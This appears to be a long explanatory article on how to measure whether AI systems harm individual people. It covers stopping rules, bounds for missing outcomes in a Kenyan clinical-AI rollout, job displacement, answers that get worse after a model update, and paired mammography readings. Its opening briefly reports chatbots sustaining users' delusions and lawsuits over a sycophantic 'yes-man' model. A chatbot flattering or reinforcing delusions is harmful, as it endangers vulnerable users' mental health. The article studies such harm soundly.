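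Reports are much better at establishing that harm can happen, and how. Jared Moore, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, and colleagues analyzed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, drawing partly on the project's material. They found that the person and the chatbot both contributed to the growth of delusions, which the person started and the chatbot sustained. A single confirmed case disproves a claim of no harm, and a complete chat log can provide stronger evidence of cause than any rate, though it may still be inconclusive. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and notes that reported links between conversations and deaths do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

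Drug regulators have worked with reports of suspected harm for over half a century. Since they don't know how many people had a reaction without reporting it, they often compare the share of reports that describe that reaction across drugs. Suppose that 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot describe delusions, and 50 of 1,000 reports about all others do. The shares are 15% and 5%, and their ratio of 3 would be a reason to investigate. This calculation doesn't require a count of users, but it fails if publicity has led people to associate one product with delusions. It also can't identify a product that causes more harm of every kind, because the proportions among its reports would look normal.

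It also works poorly for harms that are common without the product. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, went on sale in the United States in 1999. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. In a trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no untreated group. In a later trial of about 2,600 people, 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Like heart attacks, suicide and psychosis occur without the product, so it is rarely possible to tell the cause from a single case.

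### Checking every week

An independent safety board reviewed the data from the placebo trial while it ran and recommended stopping it early. Repeated checks need statistical methods designed for them, because false alarms add up, as they do when researchers test many groups. If an analyst tests a harmless product for harm at the 5% level as each week's data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 32% after 50. An analyst who keeps testing will eventually find a "significant" harm.

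A valid stopping rule allows for this in advance. Suppose investigators know from earlier records that μ hospitalizations should have occurred among users by now if the system had no effect, and they have counted *c*. They want to know whether the system has doubled the rate. If hospitalizations are independent, the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the observed count is under a doubled rate than under an unchanged one, is

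2*ᶜ* × e^(−μ).

The investigators raise an alarm if this ratio ever reaches 20. When the system has no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the investigators look every day for years.

| Hospitalizations expected so far | Count that triggers the alarm | Count needed in a single test planned for that moment |
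|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 16 |
| 20 | 34 | 29 |

Checking the data at any time requires a somewhat higher threshold, but it lets investigators act early. If the system doubles the rate, the alarm will typically sound after about 16 hospitalizations.

But this rule will probably never trigger an alarm if the system raises the rate by less than about 44%, because the ratio then tends to shrink as data accumulate. Years without an alarm are therefore no evidence against a rise of 10%, which could mean many victims if hospitalizations are common. The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed a version that tests for whichever increase fits the data best. It can detect smaller effects if it runs for long enough, and American health authorities have used it to monitor new vaccines.

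Those authorities can calculate an expected count because medical records contain both the vaccinations and the illnesses that follow. For chatbots, the developer has the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses, and usually nobody can connect them. A developer could apply a stopping rule to its own data, such as checking whether the weekly share of users with suicidal plans rises after a new model comes out. This would catch a sudden deterioration but miss a harm present since the first week, because that harm would be part of the baseline. The classifier would also have to stay the same. If an update lowered its specificity by 0.01 percentage points, about 80,000 of 800 million users would newly appear to be in crisis, which might trigger the stopping rule even if the model had caused no harm.

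## People missing from the data

A developer can monitor only the people who use its system, and a trial can follow only those who enroll. But a claim that AI harms no one also covers patients the researchers excluded, participants who stopped responding, people who lose work because someone else uses AI, and anyone the system harms after the study ends.

### Patients who did not answer

Before the 2026 trial in the Kenyan clinics, Penda Health gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. Penda phoned patients after eight days to ask whether they had recovered, but 61.5% of the AI group and 61.4% of the other group did not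 answer. Among those who did, 3.8% with the AI and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, but it doesn't make the patients who answer comparable. The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with what the data imply if we assume nothing about the missing people. At one extreme, all of them recovered, and at the other, none did. If a share *r* of patients answered, and a share *q* of those were not feeling better, the rate *p* among all patients satisfies

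*rq* ≤ *p* ≤ *rq* + (1 − *r*).

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer. Phoning ten times as many patients would not narrow it unless a larger share of them answered. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) credits Joel Horowitz and Manski with extending such bounds to the difference between two groups. The table gives the results for Penda's patients under three assumptions, ignoring sampling error.

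| Assumption about patients who did not answer | Not feeling better with the AI | Not feeling better without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% to 63.0% | 1.7% to 63.1% | −61.6 to +61.3 |
| Their rate is between a third of and three times the rate of those who answered | 2.2% to 8.5% | 2.5% to 9.6% | −7.3 to +5.9 |
| Their rate is the same as that of those who answered | 3.8% | 4.3% | −0.5 |

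Missing answers also widen the range of possible values for the fraction harmed. The tool could have kept at most 3.8% of the patients who answered from feeling better, but up to 63% of all patients in the AI group.

The first row is useful, even though nobody believes that every patient who missed a call was still ill, because it separates what Penda observed from what an analyst has to assume. Here the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Even to be sure that the AI group did better, an analyst would have to assume that in each group, the rate among patients who did not answer was within about 10% of the rate among those who did. A rate of 4.2% among those who did not answer, compared with 3.8% among those who did, is already at the edge of that range.

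The nearly equal response rates are somewhat reassuring, but the patients who didn't respond could still differ between the groups. Some in the AI group might have missed the call because they were in the hospital, while just as many in the other group might have felt fine and ignored an unknown number. Korom and colleagues treat their comparison of outcomes as exploratory because so many outcomes are missing.

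The nearly equal response rates are more useful under a different assumption, that the tool may have made some patients less likely to answer the phone but made none more likely. Then 38.5% of patients would have answered in either group, and only the extra 0.15% who answered without the AI distort the comparison. They make up about 0.4% of those who answered in that group. Removing that share from the healthiest respondents in one calculation, and from the sickest in another, gives a difference between −0.5 and −0.1 points. Statisticians call these trimming bounds, and *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* describes a way to tighten them and relax the assumption with data on each person. The bounds are narrow because they apply only to patients who would answer with or without the AI, and leave out the 61% who would not.

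Paying for follow-up can remove the need for some of these assumptions. Penda could have picked a few hundred of the patients it hadn't heard from at random and sent somebody to their homes. If the visitors had reached 80% of them, the share of patients with unknown outcomes would have fallen from about 61% to 12%, though with some added sampling error. Even a small share of unknown outcomes matters when harm is rare. The 2026 trial reported outcomes for 96% of the patients it enrolled, but the missing 4% still outnumber the 2% whose treatment failed.

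Other patients dropped out of the data before anyone phoned them. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the rollout, and Korom and colleagues excluded 35,522 of them. In most of those, such as requests for over-the-counter medicine, clinicians seldom write the notes that the tool checks, so the tool had little chance to harm the patients. The data also leave out 11,664 eligible visits by patients who had not agreed to Penda's consent form. The tool was more likely to affect these patients, since their clinicians presumably used it as usual. Another 1,166 patients are missing because they saw clinicians from both groups, mostly at a change of shift, when mistakes may well be more common. Korom and colleagues had follow-up data for about one visit in six.

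Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. But staff can only report harm they hear about, and a patient who got worse and went to another clinic may never have told them.

### Gains at other people's expense

A trial can miss harm even if every participant answers every call, because the people harmed may be in its control group. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers, and its employers will fill 80 jobs no matter who applies. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of the job seekers an AI tool that writes better applications.

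| | Nobody has the tool | Half have the tool | Everybody has the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired with the tool | – | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Hired without the tool | 80 of 200 | 30 of 100 | – |
| Total hired | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Without the tool, everyone would have had a 40% chance of getting a job. The tool raised its users' chances by 10 percentage points and lowered everyone else's by 10. The researchers compare the two groups in the middle column and conclude that the tool raises the chance of getting a job by 20 points. Their estimate is twice the real benefit because it includes the harm to people who didn't use the tool. If the whole town adopts the tool because of this result, the benefit disappears.

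This is the interference that the usual notation for potential outcomes rules out. To allow for it, write *Yᵢ*(*z*, *s*) for person *i*'s outcome when a share *s* of the town has the tool, with *z* = 1 if person *i* has it and *z* = 0 if not. The researchers have estimated the average of

*Yᵢ*(1, ½) − *Yᵢ*(0, ½).

The claim that no one is harmed means that *Yᵢ*(*z*, *s*) ≥ *Yᵢ*(0, 0) for everyone, including people who don't have the tool. An experiment in a single town cannot test this, because once half the town has the tool, researchers can't observe what would have happened to anyone there if no one had it.

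Interference could also have affected the Kenyan rollout. Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. If the longer visits lengthened the queue, patients in both groups waited longer, and comparing the groups would not reveal the delay. Patients who gave up and went home would be in neither group. Interference can hide benefits too. One clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", and any such improvement would make the two groups look more alike.

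### Measuring displacement in France

The solution is to compare towns as well as people. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, a study of a French program in which private agencies helped unemployed graduates under 30 find work. They sorted 235 local labor markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with one market at each level. A second lottery picked the individuals. The markets where nobody was offered help provide the baseline that a single town lacks.

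In the working paper, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) report results after eight months for people who were out of work at the start. Those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same markets who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have reported this figure as the program's benefit. But people in these markets who were not offered the program were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in markets without it. Taken at face value, the program improved the prospects of those it served by only about 0.4 points, and most of the 2.5-point gap reflected a loss to their competitors. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the program created hardly any jobs for its cost.

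The evidence for displacement is suggestive rather than strong. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. If the program was the cause, one would expect a larger loss in markets where more people had an offer, but the researchers could not detect one. They think the experiment may have been too small to do so. The losses were, as expected, larger where jobs were scarce and in occupations where graduates competed mainly with one another.

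That last finding suggests that more people lost out than the researchers counted. Some less educated workers probably lost jobs to the graduates they competed with, but the researchers had no data on anyone ineligible for the program. The job-counseling experiment that Kallus reanalyzed did not account for displacement, so Kallus's bounds apply to harm among the participants and not among the people they competed with.

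### Young workers in American payrolls

Nobody can withhold AI from part of an economy for several years, as a government can withhold a counseling program from 47 labor markets, so economists compare occupations that AI can affect more with those it can affect less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do this in the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers from the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divide them into fifths.

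Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations have no comparable shortfall.

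In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reach a less alarming conclusion about Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, from software developers to teachers, and linked about 25,000 answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT came out. By December 2024, chatbots had had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed their total hours by more than 2% either.

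These findings are compatible, because a large loss in a small group barely changes an average. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the American sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Their shortfall therefore comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. An effect of that size would fit within the Danish margin of 2%.

Humlum and Vestergaard also find that entry-level employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but the two studies disagree about the role of AI. The share of early-career workers in the Danish occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers who encourage chatbots can account for at most 0.14 points of that. Their data end 18 months before the American data, so AI may have mattered more since. But this explains only part of the difference, because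 a large gap had opened in the American data by 2024.

### What caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as a description and not as an estimate of AI's effect, and they report several reasons for caution.

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, who may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Over the whole period, young workers' employment grew by 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education reduces this gap to 9 points. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

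Employment in the most exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to dismiss, because the fall continued for more than three years after employment returned to its earlier level.

Finally, the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, which is within that survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. Some young people missing from ADP's records may be working for smaller firms.

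The losses among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

The Danish comparison does not exclude this because, like the trial in the town with 80 jobs, it compares adopters with non-adopters and cannot detect anything that happens to both. A firm without chatbots may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because a competitor with chatbots has taken its customers. Humlum and Vestergaard call the unmeasured effect on non-adopters the "missing intercept" and give reasons to think it is small. The exposed occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark has held steady at 20%, and 99.5% of non-users say that chatbots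 have not affected their pay. The first figure is an average and could hide losses among the young. The second comes from people who worked in these occupations in mid-2024, so it leaves out anyone who could not get a job in one.

### Losers without a record

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the payroll data would not identify anyone who was harmed. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and a graduate who never got an offer has no payroll record. The graduate may not know that AI was the reason either, since employers rarely explain rejections. The decline also compares mostly different people, because about nine in ten of those who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out had left that age range by June 2026.

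The Danish records follow individuals, but earnings vary too much for one person's loss to stand out. Among similar workers, changes in earnings since 2022 have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If chatbots had cut the pay of one user in 50 by 30% and left everyone else's unchanged, average pay would have fallen by 0.6%, well within the margin of error. Each affected user's loss would look like ordinary variation in earnings.

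### After the study ends

Most sore throats clear up within eight days, but a missed case of tuberculosis takes much longer to become obvious. A medical visit can also harm people who were never patients. An unnecessary antibiotic can help resistant bacteria spread, eventually to someone whom no follow-up call would find and who may not have been born when the clinician wrote the prescription.

Benefits can fade as well. The French graduates who were offered help were ahead after eight months, but Crépon and colleagues found that their advantage was temporary. Conclusions about such a program can therefore depend on how long researchers follow the participants.

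The system may change while researchers are studying it. In the first month of the Kenyan rollout, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by an estimated 4.3%, with an interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction. Penda used that month to rewrite the tool's instructions and make it faster, then began coaching clinicians to act on its warnings. Over the following seven weeks, the estimated reduction was 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%). During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which the tool had recommended oxygen. Clinicians could not reliably see its red alerts at the time. Researchers who studied only the later weeks would have missed this failure.

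The share of clinicians' visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes it flags. New staff would not have had that practice, so results from experienced users may not apply to them.

Manski's bounds also apply to people who arrive after a study, if *r* stands for the share of today's users whom the study covered. When ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 900 million weekly users, at least 11% of the users in the later count were not in the earlier one. Even if someone had measured the harm rate perfectly among the first 800 million, the rate among the 900 million could be up to 11 percentage points higher without assumptions about the newcomers. When a developer replaces the model, the study covers nobody who uses the new version, so *r* is zero and the bounds run from 0 to 100%.

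## Study designs that come closer to seeing individual harm

A developer who has just replaced a model has no data on people using the new version, but can usually still run the old one, give both the same questions, and compare the answers. A clinical trial can't make this kind of comparison because it can't treat the same patient both ways at once. With both results for each case, investigators can count the cases that got worse instead of putting bounds on their number. How much they learn about harm depends on how closely the compared results are tied to a person's welfare.

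### Counting the answers that got worse

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 test questions from 90% to 92%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Judging from the two accuracy figures alone, the number of lost answers could be anywhere from 0 to 80, by the same reasoning as for the fraction harmed. The paired results show that the update lost 30 answers and gained 50.

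Researchers at Amazon named such losses negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 3% here. The researchers compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Both copies labeled 78.3% of the images correctly, but their labels differed on 10.4%. If half of these differences were losses, switching from one copy to the other would turn 5.2% of the labels from right to wrong without changing overall accuracy. Even switching from AlexNet, an early network, to a far more accurate successor turned 3% of the labels from right to wrong.

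Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this training cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Keeping the old model would bring the rate to zero but would also prevent any improvement.

Recent language models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

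| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

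All nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons contained both gains and losses. The rates of both are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The drop of 3.9 points in the last row shrank to 0.04 when the scoring tolerated small deviations in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these deviations, but they would break a program that expects an exact format.

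Published rates are not always directly comparable, because papers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions that the old model got right. They studied a switch from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model to a small version of Qwen3. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had got right. That is 29% by their definition and 12% by Yan and colleagues' definition, which divides by all questions. On school mathematics, the new model missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old model had got right.

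A developer could try to predict which questions the old model answers correctly but the new one gets wrong, and send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of questions that looked riskiest. In one case, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it recovered 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got other questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

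Statisticians have long used paired results to test for improvement. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), on changes to the instructions given to a model, traces the approach to McNemar (1947). McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two versions differ, and compares

(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses)

with a threshold of 3.84 at the 5% level. In the example, this is 20²/80 = 5, so the improvement is statistically significant. But the test asks whether gains outnumber losses, so passing it does not mean that there were no losses.

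### When the same model gives different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some negative flips would occur even without an update. Suppose a model always answers 85% of the questions correctly, never answers 5% correctly, and gets the other 10% right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%. If a developer runs it twice, it will get about 2.5% of the questions right the first time and wrong the second. The 3% in the earlier example could therefore be mostly noise, and the developer could estimate how much by running the old model twice and counting the negative flips.

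Random variation hides real losses and creates false ones. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question, to simulate running the test once. Across the nine comparisons, these single answers showed 175 apparent losses, but only 87 were on questions that had become reliably worse. Another 115 questions had become reliably worse but showed no loss.

Always choosing the most likely next word, as Sheng and Lu did, makes the count repeatable but does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of two small Llama models, compared one such run with ten that varied randomly. The single run missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it showed were not reliable.

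Repeated runs measure the probability of a correct answer, but a user typically sees only one answer. If an update raises the success rate on a question from 50% to 90%, and the two versions' errors are independent, 5% of users get a wrong answer where the old model would have given a right one. As with the coin tosses in the A/B test, it is disputable whether the update harmed these users, since it improved everyone's chances.

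A worse result inside a system may also make no difference to its final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) compared search tools that retrieve passages for a language model to use in its answers. On 143 questions, one newer tool missed a relevant passage that an older one had found. Only 24 answers changed from right to wrong, because the other 119 were already wrong. A paired test, like any test of outputs, does not show whether a wrong answer harms anybody. It also covers only the questions asked. If a test of 1,000 questions finds no negative flips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three.

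### Two readings of the same mammogram

A radiologist and an AI can read the same medical image without affecting each other, so a study can compare their readings for each patient. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) did this with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to call the woman back. This process found 269 cancers.

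| Cancers | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist flagged | 227 | 23 | 250 |
| Neither radiologist flagged | 19 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 246 | Unknown | Unknown |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as the two radiologists together, but not the same ones. If the hospital had replaced the second radiologist with the AI, it would have found 261 cancers instead of 250. It would have found 19 additional cancers but missed 8 that the two radiologists found, so about 1 woman in 7,000 would have wrongly received a normal result because of the change. The study identified these women without missing their cancers, because a flag from any reader was enough to start the discussion.

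A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the types of cancer matter as well as the numbers. It found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. The AI was the only reader to flag 10 of them, and it missed 13. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have gained those 10 detections and lost four or five others. That comparison counts every cancer equally, but the nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a type with a relatively good outlook, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

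Some of the losses would occur without AI, because radiologists also differ from one another. In the German study, an average radiologist flagged 88 of the 115 cancers, and the usual pair flagged 105. A replacement radiologist would therefore also find some cancers and miss others that the first did not. Two runs of the same language model can differ in a similar way.

The unknown cells in the table are harder to fill. Women whom nobody flagged did not have a biopsy, so the table omits any cancer that all three readers missed. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* filled part of this gap with two years of Danish follow-up data. It applied an AI to 249,402 past screenings and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. When set to flag about as many healthy women as these radiologists did, the AI flagged 1,156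 of the cancers that screening had found, while the radiologists flagged 1,252. But the AI also flagged 117 cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, between screenings, while the radiologists flagged 39. Counting both kinds reduces the AI's shortfall from 96 cancers to 18. The first count favored radiologists because their decisions had determined which cancers screening found.

### One course of treatment

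Even complete data on who had cancer would not show who was better off, because investigators who read a woman's images twice still see the outcome of only one decision about her care. For the 19 women whose cancer only the AI flagged, nobody knows what would have happened if the hospital had sent them home. Early diagnosis may have saved some of them. Others may have had a cancer so slow-growing that it would never have caused them problems, in which case the treatment harmed them.

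Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot compare how many cancers would appear later under each way of reading the images. That comparison requires a trial in which different women get different procedures, such as MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. According to HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows*, the rates of these later cancers in MASAI were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. These averages are reassuring, but each woman's potential outcome under the other procedure is again missing, so the share of women who had a later cancer because of the AI could be anything from zero to 1.55 per 1,000.

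### Recording advice without showing it

In shadow mode, an AI system runs during ordinary work and logs its advice, but the people making decisions never see that advice. Investigators can then compare it with what a doctor decided for the same patient and what happened next.

Logging what an AI would have recommended, before anyone uses it, can put an upper limit on how many patients it could harm. Suppose that 9,700 of 10,000 patients recover, and that the AI would have disagreed with the doctor's decision for 400 of the 10,000, of whom 380 recovered. If the AI can affect patients only by changing a decision, it could have kept at most those 380 from recovering, or 3.8% of all patients. Without the log, the limit would have been 97%, since any patient who recovered might not have recovered with the AI.

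The assumption could fail because a doctor who sees a green signal may stop looking for a problem they would otherwise have found. Agreement between doctor and AI therefore does not prove that the AI would have been harmless. Shadow mode also does not record how doctors would have reacted to the advice, and some would have rejected bad recommendations or ignored good ones.

During the 2025 rollout in Kenya, Korom and colleagues ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians who did not have access to it. They used the log to measure the share of these clinicians' visits that ended with a problem that would have triggered a red alert. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda concluded that many were not acting on them, so an absence of harm in that month would have been little evidence that the advice itself was safe.

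Shadow mode raises an ethical problem when the advice is good, because a red alert that nobody sees might have helped a patient. Investigators therefore need a rule for when to reveal an alert.

### The same person with and without the AI

In a crossover trial, each participant spends some time with the treatment and some time without it, in random order. A single-person (N-of-1) trial repeats this alternation many times. These designs come closest to observing an individual effect, but they work only if the periods they compare are alike apart from the treatment and chance.

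Suppose a translator's output varies by chance around an average, with a standard deviation of *σ* = 10 pages a week. If she works *k* weeks with an AI assistant and *k* weeks without it, the standard error of the estimated effect is

*σ*√(2/*k*).

After ten weeks of each, the margin of error is about 9 pages. Reducing it to 5 pages takes about 31 weeks of each, or more than a year in total.

With only one week with the assistant and one week without it, the results for individual translators are almost meaningless. Even if the assistant raised every translator's output by exactly 5 pages, 36% would still produce less in their week with it because output varies from week to week, and it would be wrong to count any of them as harmed.

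Repeated periods make it possible to separate real differences between people from chance. If each person's weekly output varies independently by *σ*, and *Dᵢ* is person *i*'s output in one week with the AI minus their output in one week without it, then

variance of *Dᵢ* = variance of *τᵢ* + 2*σ*².

Researchers can measure *σ* by observing translators over repeated weeks under the same condition. If the variance of *Dᵢ* is 300 and *σ* is 10, the individual effects have a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 pages. If those effects are normally distributed with an average gain of 5 pages, about 31% of translators would lose output. An ordinary randomized experiment could only put bounds on the variance of the individual effects.

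Alternating a person between conditions works only if the effects are reversible. Nobody can alternate between an early and a late cancer diagnosis, or between getting a job and not getting it. There must also be no carry-over, meaning that what happens in one period does not affect the next.

Carry-over can turn a harm into an apparent benefit. Suppose the translator would produce 100 pages a week if she had never used AI. With the assistant she produces 110, but she gets out of practice and manages only 90 the following week without it. A trial that alternates weekly would show a benefit of 20 pages a week, even though her average over the two weeks is 100, the same as if she had never used AI.

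Skills can carry over in the other direction too. The Kenyan clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that AI Consult flags, so in a crossover trial they would have done better in their weeks without it than if they had never used it, and the tool would have looked less useful. Investigators can leave a gap between periods, called a washout, for such effects to fade. This works for a drug that leaves the body within days, but not for what a student has learned from an AI tutor. Crossover trials are therefore best suited to short-lived effects on frequent tasks, such as the time it takes to answer routine emails.

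### Proofs that cover every input

All these designs examine a limited number of cases. A formal proof can cover every case, as long as the claim is about something mathematics can describe exactly.

A program that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, far too many to test, but a proof has to cover only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first. Otherwise, it returns the second. Either way, the result is one of the two numbers and is no smaller than the other, so the program is correct for every pair.

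Proofs about useful software are far longer, but language models can now help write them. The company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics of a project called VEIL. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, this took only one to two times as long as writing the paper on the project, and it revealed a real bug.

Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No realistic number of tests could provide the same assurance for that program and those inputs, but the proof would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure.

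It doesn't matter much that a language model wrote the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and a model that makes things up has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The checker cannot verify that the proved statement is the one people care about. If the specification for the program above required only a result at least as large as both numbers, a program that always returned the largest possible 64-bit number would satisfy it. Succinct ran into a subtler version of this problem when a mistake in the part people have to take on trust weakened one of the theorems.

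A proof can sometimes rule out negative flips. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a program that translates C code into computer instructions and that its developers proved correct. Similarly, if an AI rewrites a hospital's billing software to run faster, a proof could show that the new version produces the same bill as the old one for every possible input. No patient could then be worse off because of a changed bill. The argument works because the old software provides an exact baseline and the new version is not supposed to change any result. It would not work for most AI systems, which are useful because they change results.

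For those systems, "no person is worse off" has no comparable specification. For example, the developers of software that recommends drug doses could prove that it never exceeds the limit in a published table for a patient's weight. But a patient with a rare gene might react badly to a dose within the limit, or a nurse might type in the wrong weight. The specification also sets no minimum, so a dose might be too low to work, and even a program that never recommended any drug would satisfy it.

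To prove that no patient is worse off, the developers would need a formal description of each patient's body, of what doctors and patients do with the advice, and of what would have happened without it. They would also have to define "worse off" precisely enough for a computer to check. They could prove a theorem about such a model, but they would still need experiments and samples, with all their limits, to check whether the model describes real patients. The model would also have to include people who, like Esther, never use the system, because a theorem about the system's inputs and outputs would not cover them.

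## Weaker claims that evidence can support

If neither a proof nor an experiment can establish that a system harms no one, its developer can still make a smaller claim that other people can check. Such a claim has six parts:

With confidence *C*, at most a share *e* of people in population *P* suffer harm of kind and size *H* over time *T*, compared with baseline *B*.

Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the AI's help in the Kenyan clinics "was safe". Put in this form, their evidence supports the following claim:

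AI Consult causes a hospitalization or death that reviewers can attribute to it (*H*) within 14 days (*T*) in at most 1 in 1,040 patients (*e*), compared with the same care without the tool (*B*). The claim has 95% confidence (*C*) and applies to consenting, non-emergency patients like those who visited 16 private clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025 (*P*).

The 1 in 1,040 comes from the rule of three and the researchers' planning assumption about patients who share a clinician. A reader of the word "safe" might expect several things that the longer claim leaves out:

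- That nobody comes to serious harm. Among a million such patients, about 960 could.
- That the tool causes no lesser harm, such as a wrong prescription that prolongs an illness.
- That no harm appears after two weeks or escapes the reviewers.
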